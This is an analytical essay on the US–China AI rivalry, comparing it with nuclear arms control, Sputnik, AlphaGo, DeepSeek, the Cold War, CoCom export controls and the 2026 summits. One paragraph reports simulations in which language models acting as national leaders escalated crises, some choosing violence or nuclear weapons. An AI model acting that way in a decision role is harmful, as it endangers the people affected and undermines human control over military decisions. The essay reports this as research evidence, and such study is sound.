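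Arbel and Tokson also think that talk of a race can start one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds with more of its own, which leaves both less safe. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Arbel and Tokson's claim is plausible, but testing it would require separating China's response to American rhetoric from its response to American companies' progress, which they do not attempt.

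Whether two rivals can cooperate depends more on whether one would gain by speeding ahead while the other held back than on what their rivalry is called. If one would gain, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, and an agreement needs inspection or punishment to survive. If leads are brief and unsafe systems harm their owners, as Arbel and Tokson believe, the situation is closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by working together, as long as each trusts the other not to run off after a rabbit. Kluth would like the United States and China to play a stag hunt, but Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins" fits a prisoner's dilemma.

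### How well the nuclear rules worked

The *Foreign Affairs* article also argues that people who want to copy the nuclear system exaggerate its success. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within a decade, and today only nine do. In Minval's translation, the article offers explanations other than the treaty and the inspectors, which often get the credit. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build a bomb and succeeded.

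If pressure and cost were the main limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, a country that copies the IAEA for AI will be copying the wrong part of the system. The United States could threaten to withdraw military support from Taiwan, but it has no such leverage over China. What remains of nuclear arms control is also weak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House nevertheless thinks agreements on AI in the nuclear field may be easier to reach than many others, because concern about AI has already produced modest cooperation.

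Fujimoto and Benz know that the analogy is imperfect but keep it for three reasons. Military AI could cause harm on a similar scale. Nuclear arms control has the longest record of hostile superpowers building ways to check on each other. And AI researchers already understand the basic ideas of deterrence. That familiarity justifies using the analogy to explain a problem, but it isn't evidence that a policy will work. The similarity in harm is open to dispute, since CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI instead with a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways.

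Their second reason is the best, and they use it cautiously. They limit the comparison to military AI, where "arms race" fits better, and say arms control in its present form is not ready for the task. They cite experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violence or even nuclear weapons. Missiles don't make such choices, so a negotiator who had studied only missiles would not expect this behavior.

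Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recommends norms for responsible behaviour over attempts to lock AI down, because tens of companies and countries are developing it. Norms need less inspection than a treaty, but a government that suspects its rival of cheating will still want a way to check. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, advises governments to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. American and Soviet scientists held such an exchange in July 1989, aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. They tested whether radiation detectors could find the nuclear warhead on one of the ship's missiles, and the detectors found it. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar trial in a data centre, with one team hiding a large training run among ordinary work and the other trying to find it.

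## Sputnik moments, from 1957 to AlphaGo and DeepSeek

In the late 1950s American officials had no reliable way to count Soviet missiles. When the Soviet Union put Sputnik, an 84-kilogram satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957, many Americans concluded that the Soviets were ahead in missiles too. A "Sputnik moment" now means a rival's visible technical success that people take as proof their own country has fallen behind and must respond. Commentators said China had one in 2016–17, when AlphaGo, a program from a Google laboratory, beat the best human players of Go, an ancient Chinese board game. They said the United States had one in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model.

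### The satellite and the missile gap

President Eisenhower was calmer than his critics. On 8 October 1957 Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told him that the Army could have launched a satellite with its Redstone rocket more than a year earlier. The administration had preferred to keep its satellite project separate from its missiles. Quarles added that the Soviets had unintentionally helped the United States by setting a precedent for flying satellites over other countries, which American spy satellites would soon need to do. The next day Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

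Eisenhower's critics had some good reasons for alarm. The rocket that carried Sputnik, the R-7, was also an intercontinental ballistic missile, which the Soviets had first flown successfully in August. On 3 November they launched a half-tonne satellite with a dog aboard. On 6 December the United States first tried to launch a satellite, but the rocket rose about a metre and exploded in front of television cameras. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, held weeks of hearings on American weakness.

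Eisenhower had asked a committee that spring to study fallout shelters. On 7 November it delivered the Gaither Report, which Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC 68, had helped to write. The report went well beyond shelters. It warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959, and it proposed spending about $44 billion over five years. Eisenhower rejected most of the advice, but someone leaked the report to the press in December. In 1958 he and Congress created ARPA, an agency for advanced military research now called DARPA, and NASA, the civilian space agency. They also passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and teaching in science and foreign languages.

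In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Senator John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because U-2 spy planes had found no missile bases. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, and he would not reveal the flights. Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had around 40 ICBMs.

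The R-7 was huge and took many hours to prepare, so Nikita Khrushchev built only a few and waited for a better missile. Meanwhile, he boasted that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. Americans were right to infer from Sputnik that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, but they had no grounds for inferring how many it would build.

The mistaken belief in a missile gap had lasting effects. Kennedy's administration knew by late 1961 that the gap favoured the United States, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. American superiority was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. The United States would have built some ICBMs anyway, since Eisenhower had given them the highest priority in 1955, so the mistaken belief affected how many it built and when more than whether it built them.

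### What the shock paid for

People who call for a new Sputnik moment are usually thinking of the institutions created in 1958. Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* argues that Sputnik exposed a gap in how the United States organised research, that DARPA filled it, and that the internet and GPS followed. It proposes a national consortium to develop artificial general intelligence, modelled partly on DARPA.

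DARPA's record is impressive but only loosely connected to the panic of 1957. The agency began mainly as a home for space and missile projects and soon lost most of its space work to NASA and the armed services. In 1962, after the missile gap had disappeared, it opened the office that later paid for the first version of the internet. The article's other examples are the arms production of the Second World War and a semiconductor consortium of the 1980s. All of its examples are successes that followed an alarm, so they cannot show how often alarms lead to useful spending. A full count would also have to include the shelters that made up more than half of the Gaither committee's proposed budget.

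The education act is a better example for advocates. Supporters of federal education funding had failed for years to get a general bill through Congress, and Carl Elliott, one of the act's sponsors, was already holding hearings on student aid before the launch. Sputnik gave them the votes for a plan they had largely worked out. So a shock can lead to useful investment when people already have a sensible proposal, even if they justify it with a mistaken claim about the enemy.

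Apollo, the programme that landed Americans on the Moon in July 1969, came from a later shock. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and the Bay of Pigs invasion failed the following week. On 20 April Kennedy asked Johnson, by then vice president, whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win". In a taped meeting in November 1962 he told NASA's head, James Webb, that he was not that interested in space and that the race with the Soviets justified the spending. Apollo cost about $25 billion. The Soviet leadership did not commit to landing a man on the Moon until 1964.

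Hatz's review includes a 2022 study by the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart, who uses the space race to show how prestige drives competition over technology and suggests that the United States and China may compete over AI in a similar way. Kennedy's memorandum supports Barnhart's view of the space race. A leader who wants prestige will look for a feat that is visible and winnable, which may not be the most useful one. The same motive could lead a government to spend heavily on topping the rankings of AI models while neglecting the slower work of getting hospitals and factories to use them.

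### AlphaGo and the Chinese plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 280 million people in China watched live. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, and Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reports that Beijing blocked live coverage. On 20 July that year the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor, made the connection famous in his book *AI Superpowers*, which describes Ke Jie's defeat as the Sputnik moment that set off Beijing's rush to catch up.

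Much of the evidence for this story comes from a single newspaper article. Quartz reports that two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times*, which did not name them, that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan. Axios and *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cite the same newspaper. The professors were well placed to know, but "played a role" is a much weaker claim than Lee's.

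The order of events rules out part of the story:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | State Council guidelines on the internet economy call for investment in AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol; China's new five-year plan names AI as a priority for emerging industries |
| July 2016 | The government lists 15 large science projects for 2030, without AI |
| September 2016 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering convenes experts to draft a strategy called AI 2.0 |
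| February 2017 | The government adds AI 2.0 to the list of large projects |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its AI plan |

Fudan University's notice on the September meeting, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), describes the experts' task as drafting a strategy for leading in AI by 2030. They planned to start from big data, group intelligence, reasoning across different media, hybrid intelligence and unmanned systems. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes nearly the same list in the 2017 plan. The drafting was therefore under way more than eight months before Ke Jie lost, so his defeat cannot have started it.

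Lee Sedol's defeat could have, since it came six months before the meeting. But if it prompted officials to rethink their strategy at once, as the two professors said, it is odd that they left AI off the July list. Perhaps the list was too far advanced to change. Work on the strategy may also have begun before either match. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020) covers a paper by Chinese researchers, many of whom took part in the plan, and gives the plan's dates as 2015–2030.

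Officials also had other motives. Ding considers economic growth the main one and finds that Chinese planners followed American AI strategy closely. Creemers and colleagues think the plan was shaped in part by the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and tied AI to nearly all its other programmes. Creemers also contrasts the plan with the Moon landing, which had one clear goal, and compares it to a list for Santa Claus. The State Council did present AI as "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), so rivalry mattered, but that does not show that AlphaGo alerted the government to it.

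China would probably have had a national AI plan without AlphaGo. The matches may have brought it forward or won it more money and attention, much as Sputnik helped the education act. Historians would need the leadership's papers from the spring and summer of 2016 to say more.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 per cent. American stock markets lost about $1 trillion in all, according to Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek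 AI Shock, a Year Later*. President Trump said the same day that the release should be a wake-up call for American industry, and members of Congress argued over whether to tighten controls on chip exports.

Investors were reacting mainly to a claim about cost. The Diplomat's *China’s DeepSeek Is America’s AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) said that a Chinese model had matched the leading American ones with a tiny fraction of the chips. The best-known figure, about $5.6 million, came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model from which it built R1. It covered 2.788 million hours of chip time for the final training run, at $2 an hour. DeepSeek pointed out that this left out earlier experiments, salaries and the price of buying the chips. The figure also excluded the further training that turned V3 into R1. Some people wrongly compared this partial cost with an American company's whole budget. Still,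 DeepSeek had trained a strong model efficiently on chips weaker than the best American ones.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) judged in *A Sputnik moment for artificial intel?* that DeepSeek had combined existing methods more effectively than its American competitors but had yet to show that it could invent new ones. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* likewise denies that DeepSeek's release was a turning point.

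R1 also differed from Sputnik in that no government built it. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* notes that three other Chinese laboratories announced rival models at about the same time, and says the government probably coordinated the announcements. The timing is weak evidence of coordination, since companies also like to announce products before the Lunar New Year. Ifri (2025), a French research institute, describes DeepSeek as a firm of 143 people with unclear ties to the authorities, whose success may have been a pleasant surprise in Beijing.

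American companies responded without a national programme. According to Sherwood News, Meta's executives reportedly panicked and its engineers rushed to add step-by-step reasoning to Llama 4, the company's next model. The launch went badly, and Mark Zuckerberg then set up an expensive new research team. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was more relaxed. He expected cheaper AI to increase total use, as more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption.

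Nadella's forecast has held up better than the market's. A year later, Nvidia's shares had risen 58 per cent since the fall, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Because they had first dropped 17 per cent, this left them about 31 per cent above their price before the release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the original response a "massive overreaction". The share price is good evidence that DeepSeek had not destroyed the demand for chips, but little evidence of whether Chinese models had caught up.

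Comparisons of the models themselves are more useful for that. According to the article from Tufts University, American firms still led on every measure of chips, model quality and sales a year after R1 came out. But the lead in quality may be short. According to Hamiltonian Journal, Chinese models have cut the gap in test scores from years to months. The journal has a reason to stress how fast China is catching up, because its article calls for a national programme, but even a gap of months means China is still behind.

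### A lead, a threat and a remedy

Someone who calls an event a Sputnik moment claims that a rival is ahead, that its lead is dangerous, and that a national effort will fix the problem. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be false while the others are true.

The claim of a lead is false if the other side can match the feat, or if success at it does not carry over to the abilities that matter. In 1957, the Redstone rocket would have been evidence that the United States could match Sputnik. The satellite photographs of 1961 were evidence that the Soviet success had not carried over to the abilities that mattered. A Go program from the Chinese company Tencent won an international computer tournament in March 2017, a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, though AlphaGo did not compete. For AI models, the best check is a range of tests that the developer has not seen, run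 by someone with no stake in the result.

To refute the claim that a rival's lead is a threat, one would have to show that the rival cannot use it to do harm or has not built the means to do so. Four Soviet missiles could not have disarmed the United States. AlphaGo could only play Go. DeepSeek's R1 helped some American firms earn money because they could download it and build products on it. A Chinese model that broke into well-defended networks more reliably than any American system could protect them would be a much more serious warning, even if it scored lower on mathematics.

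The claim about the remedy fails if the same investment would have happened anyway, or if countries and companies without a national programme did just as well. Meta and its competitors spent heavily after R1 with their own money, so advocates of a government consortium need to name something useful that private companies would not pay for. They could point to safety research or power lines, but the need for either does not depend on who is ahead.

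Disproving the missile gap took nearly four years. Researchers could test R1's abilities the day it came out, but they could not check how much DeepSeek had spent on it, and the spending was what frightened investors.

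## Whether US–China technology rivalry is a new Cold War

People who call for a new Sputnik moment assume that the United States is again in a contest like the one it had with the Soviet Union. Calling the rivalry with China a new cold war can mean either that it belongs to a general class of cold wars, of which history has many, or that it resembles one member of that class, the US–Soviet contest of about 1947 to 1991. The first claim is easier to defend, but a government can learn much less from it.

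In *The New Cold War* (2021), Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis, both historians of American strategy, argue that the United States and China are in a cold war if the term simply means a long international rivalry. But they say the rivalry is not the Cold War, which particular adversaries waged over particular issues, such as the balance of power after 1945. They also point out that some cold wars in the general sense led to fighting and others did not.

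"A long rivalry" is a loose definition. Most people who use the term have something narrower in mind:

- two great powers regard each other as their main threat for decades;
- each prepares for war with the other but avoids fighting it directly;
- they compete for influence in other countries, and through trade, technology and propaganda;
- neither expects one treaty to end the contest soon.

The United States and China fit this description fairly well. So did Britain and Russia in the late nineteenth century, and Britain and Germany before 1914. Britain and Russia settled their main disputes in 1907, but Britain and Germany went to war. Knowing only that a rivalry is a cold war is therefore not enough to predict how it will end or whether export controls will work. People turn to the Soviet case for advice on such matters, but they need to show that it is similar enough to the US–China rivalry.

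### The argument among historians

Niall Ferguson wrote in the *New York Times* in December 2019 that a new cold war with China had already begun. He thought a trade dispute had turned into a contest over technology and ideology, but that a strong rival might benefit Americans by pushing them to invest in AI and quantum computing. Brands and Gaddis thought the matter was "no longer debatable" by 2021, because Xi Jinping had declared such a rivalry and both American parties had accepted the challenge. That is good evidence of what leaders believed in 2021, but weaker evidence of a lasting cold war, because the leaders of both countries said something quite different in 2026.

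Thomas Christensen, a political scientist who had worked on China policy in the State Department, argues in *There Will Not Be a New Cold War* (2021) that the rivalry lacks three connected features of the Soviet one. The two powers are not fighting a worldwide ideological struggle for the loyalty of other countries, the world economy has not split into two blocs, and China does not lead an alliance system of the kind that fought in Korea and Vietnam. He concedes that the military competition in Asia is real but says it is not new. Christensen first wrote the article for the Library of Congress in August 2019, according to SIWPS's *Thomas Christensen in Foreign Affairs*, before the war in Ukraine and most of the chip controls.

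Two Cold War historians made related objections in 2019. Odd Arne Westad wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China is much more a part of the world economy than the Soviet Union was, and is driven more by nationalism than by a wish to spread communism. Melvyn Leffler, in *The Atlantic*, stressed the conditions in which the Cold War began. In 1945 Germany and Japan lay in ruins, communist parties were strong in France and Italy, and European empires were starting to break up. American officials feared that Moscow would benefit. China has no such opening. Leffler's argument is strong against anyone who expects the events of 1947 to repeat, but a similar rivalry can develop from different conditions.

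Michael McFaul, the American ambassador to Russia from 2012 to 2014, takes a middle position. He examined the comparison in *The Washington Quarterly* (McFaul 2020) and again in his book *Autocrats vs. Democrats* (2025). He accepts that two superpowers with opposed systems of government are again competing, but not that China is as ambitious or as isolated as the Soviet Union was. He therefore uses the Cold War partly as a list of mistakes to avoid, such as exaggerating the enemy's strength. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *To Win the "New Cold War" Forget the "First Cold War"* quotes Nick Bisley, who expects something "more complex, harder to manage" that will last much longer.

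### Feature by feature

These writers disagree partly because they emphasize different features, several of which can be measured. For the Soviet Union, the table uses US Commerce Department figures for trade, Angus Maddison's estimates of economic size, the Federation of American Scientists' warhead counts, and former diplomat Yale Richmond's estimate of exchange visitors. For China, it uses data from the US Census Bureau, the International Monetary Fund, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Institute of International Education.

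| Feature | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Goods trade between them | $4.5 billion in 1979, about 1% of American trade | About $415 billion in 2025, or 7% (11% in 2024) |
| Rival's economy as a share of the American one | 43% in 1973, by purchasing power | About 134% in 2025 by purchasing power, 63% at market exchange rates |
| Rival's formal allies | Seven in the Warsaw Pact of 1955 | One, North Korea |
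| Ideology | Moscow funded communist parties abroad | Beijing promotes its system but rarely asks others to adopt it |
| Warheads, rival against United States | 3,300 to 25,500 in 1962; 40,000 to 23,000 in 1986 | At least 600 to 3,700 in January 2025 |
| Proxy wars | Korea, Vietnam, Angola, Afghanistan | None on that scale |
| People exchanged | About 50,000 Soviet visitors over 30 years | About 266,000 Chinese students in 2024–25 alone |

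The two rivalries differ most in commercial ties and economic size. American companies had some $120 billion of direct investment in China in 2024, but had almost none in the Soviet Union. On Maddison's figures, the Soviet economy never reached half the size of the American one, so the United States could expect to outlast it, but no one can assume the same about China. Other countries depend on China too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre, found that about 70 per cent of economies traded more with China than with the United States in 2023.

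How closely China's nuclear position resembles the Soviet Union's depends on the year chosen for comparison. China's arsenal is growing and is about 16 per cent of the size of the American military stockpile, close to the Soviet share of 13 per cent at the time of the Cuban missile crisis. It is far from the parity of the 1970s, which made arms control possible. The resemblance to the earlier period should worry anyone who takes comfort from how the Cold War ended, because its most dangerous crises came while the Soviet arsenal was much smaller than the American one.

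Recent evidence on proxy wars has weakened Christensen's argument. The United States has armed Ukraine since 2022, and Chinese companies have sold Russia machine tools and drone parts. But China has not openly sent weapons, and Russia is fighting for its own aims. A direct clash between American and Chinese forces is more likely over Taiwan.

Two of these features are becoming more like the Soviet case. China's share of American trade fell by about a third in a single year, and the number of Chinese students in the United States is well below its 2019–20 peak of 373,000. Even after several more years of such declines, the two countries would still be far more connected than the United States and the Soviet Union were.

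### CoCom and the chip controls

Technology offers the closest parallel, because the United States has tried to keep advanced technology from both the Soviet Union and China. From 1950 the Western allies coordinated their embargo through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It met in Paris, had no treaty, and decided by consensus. By the end its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept lists of restricted weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods, which each government enforced under its own law. From 1952 the allies applied a stricter list to China than to the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 to win more trade.

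The members often quarrelled. In 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France and others told their companies to honour the contracts, and he gave way within five months. Americans wanted to sell too. Michael Mastanduno's history *Economic Containment* (1992) recounts that in the 1970s the United States became the member that asked for the most exceptions.

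The Soviet Union also got around CoCom's export controls. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine shipped a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines with controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although some of those submarines were at sea before the machines arrived. Soviet intelligence also ran a large programme to steal designs, and a KGB officer revealed the programme to France in 1981.

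Soviet planners decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers, released in 1964, to replace what they could not buy. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Copying gave the Soviet Union usable machines but kept it years behind. CoCom was not the only cause of the gap, because central planning also gave factories little reason to improve their products.

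The controls on China began in October 2022 with a rule the United States wrote alone. It restricted sales of the best AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it covered many foreign goods produced with American technology. The Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking machines, added their own restrictions in 2023. No committee like CoCom coordinates these controls. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and works by consensus, so Washington can't use it against China.

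China has found gaps in export controls, as the Soviet Union did. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. And they can train their own models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CoCom did not face this problem, because a milling machine could not be copied from its output.

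China has gone further than the Soviet Union did in replacing foreign technology with its own. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip that many American officials had thought its supplier could not make. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machine, a type that only the Dutch company ASML sells, though the prototype had not yet produced working chips. If leads in such machines last longer than leads in AI methods, as Arbel and Tokson expect, controls on equipment should hold up better than attempts to keep ideas secret.

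The United States has both limited chip sales to China and allowed them. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful but older chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue, but few orders followed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was building its own chips instead and was "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent has reason to say so because he is defending both the sales and the limits.

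In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close the rental gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can apply to chips already installed. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and repeals the Biden administration's never-enforced plan to ration chips among countries.

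The Commerce Department had previously told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department's announcement describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, and takes this as a sign of a split within the government. CoCom required its members to agree with one another, while the chip controls depend more on whether American agencies agree and how far foreign companies obey American law.

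Even close partners object when Washington tries to set their export controls. The Egyptian news site El Balad (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, on a visit to Beijing, said export controls were for his country to decide and that the US Congress should not pass a bill tightening limits on chipmaking equipment. Reagan met the same objection over the Soviet gas pipeline. The Cold War is a useful guide here, since allies accept controls more readily when they have helped to write them.

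### What each side can withhold

The Soviet Union had little that the West could not buy elsewhere. When it cut its exports of manganese and chrome in 1949, American steelmakers, who needed both, found other suppliers. China's position is much stronger. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and makes an even larger share of the strongest magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. When it began to require export licences for several of these metals in April 2025, carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week. That October Trump and Xi agreed on a truce that suspended some of each side's newest restrictions.

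China is also vulnerable because it needs foreign lithography machines, memory chips and design software. Both countries rely on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced processors, and a war over the island would deprive them both of that supply.

Some firms depend on factories on both sides of the rivalry. Nexperia makes simple chips in Europe and packages most of them in China. In 2025, after the Dutch authorities took control of the company from its Chinese owner, Beijing blocked exports from its Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned of stoppages. The dispute was still in the Dutch courts in late 2026. Cold War embargoes mostly lost the seller some business, whereas now either side can stop the other's factories. Since the shortages of 2025, each has been looking for other suppliers.

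### Three summits and an AI dialogue

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed to set up a Board of Trade and begin talks on AI. Bessent said the AI talks should help keep powerful models from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two countries also adopted a new description of their relations, "constructive strategic stability".

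Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Shortly before the visit, officials held the first AI talks during a round of trade negotiations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The two governments then announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts.

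The United States and China agreed on recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site. That is about 28 per cent of US exports to China in 2025 and about 10 per cent of US imports from China. The two countries also extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to write an action plan for strategic stability. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the Chinese account left out chips, rare earths and the truce. It also reports that China was on course to meet its promise to buy soybeans but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it had promised.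 Rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level.

That day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a sentence Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. EconoTimes' *Trump's Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) found no specific steps to carry out the declaration. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed to this in 2024 for nuclear weapons only. Neither government has explained how it would check the broader agreement.

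Less conspicuous meetings also took place. Naval officers met in Shanghai that week to discuss safety at sea, and on 23 and 24 November officials held the Board of Trade's first talks on farm goods (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the governments had set the next round of AI talks for 27 November, as part of Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng's trade negotiations. Trump said he expected to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

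Journalists have compared the incident channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. A 1971 agreement is a closer match. In it, the superpowers promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. It was clear what counted as such an accident, but nobody has yet defined an AI incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gave the example of an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says that each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and then both would have to agree on how serious an event must be to count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that officials have also not said who would staff the channel or what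 should follow an alert.

Bessent also wants to compare methods of testing models before release. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, urges the two sides to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This agenda is modest, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

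Friendly summits can take place during a cold war. Richard Nixon went to Moscow in May 1972 and signed the first limits on nuclear arms, and that summer the Soviet Union bought large amounts of American grain. Three years later, the two countries were backing opposite sides in Angola. A November 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika summarises in Russian, directly compares US–China relations with détente. It reports a quiet consensus among Chinese experts that American hostility will return when Trump leaves office, if not sooner, and says that Beijing is using the time to secure agreements a later president may want to keep. If that is right, both governments are preparing for a long rivalry during the current pause.

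### Britain and Germany before 1914

Westad himself, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024, compared the United States and China with Britain and Germany before the First World War. This comparison fits the economic facts much better than the Cold War does. Britain bought about 14 per cent of Germany's exports in 1913, more than any other country. Germany had overtaken Britain in heavy industry and made more than twice as much steel. It began building a large battle fleet in 1898, which the British took as a threat to their trade and their islands.

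The two countries also depended on each other's technology. Britain imported about four-fifths of its dyes from Germany and nearly all its magnetos, which supplied the spark in petrol engines. When war broke out, it had to build these industries in a hurry. British naval planners had hoped to use London's control of shipping, insurance and credit to wreck the German economy quickly. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues that the government approved this plan in 1912 and abandoned it within weeks of the war's start, because it hurt British business and angered the United States. Other historians doubt that the plan was ever so definite. If Lambert is right, the episode is a warning to anyone who expects export controls to win a contest with little harm to the country that imposes them.

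Relations between Britain and Germany had been improving just before the First World War. By 1912 Germany was putting its army ahead of its navy, and in June 1914 the two governments settled a long dispute over a railway to Baghdad. Six weeks later they were at war because of a quarrel between Austria and Serbia. So the 2026 summits between the US and China don't rule out a much worse ending than the Cold War's.

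The Anglo-German comparison fails in other respects. Neither Britain nor Germany had a weapon that could destroy the other within hours, and Germany had land borders with two of its enemies. Britain went to war when Germany invaded Belgium and threatened to dominate the continent, and trade played little part in that decision. Taiwan is the closest equivalent to Belgium today. The Strategy Bridge's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* offers a stranger precedent, the Goths, whom Rome admitted to its empire in 376. This precedent captures how China grew strong inside an American-led order, but Rome and the Goths had no comparable industries or weapons.

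### Containment, arms control and managed trade

Anyone who accepts the Soviet comparison will find containment attractive. George Kennan argued in 1947 that if the West patiently blocked Soviet expansion, the Soviet system would eventually mellow or break up. In *Containment Can Work Against China, Too* (2021), Brands acknowledges important differences between the two rivals but thinks the Cold War still gives clear guidance. A hostile review of one of his books, reproduced in Bunk's *The Disastrous Return of Cold War Strategy*, argues that making rivals pay exorbitantly has never worked.

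Edel and Brands, in *The Real Origins of the US-China Cold War*, ask whether the rivalry comes from Xi's ambition, communist rule, the nature of international politics or America's own conduct. Kennan's strategy makes sense if the rivalry comes from the Chinese political system and that system is brittle. But if any rising power would behave as China does, waiting for the Communist Party to fall will not end the rivalry.

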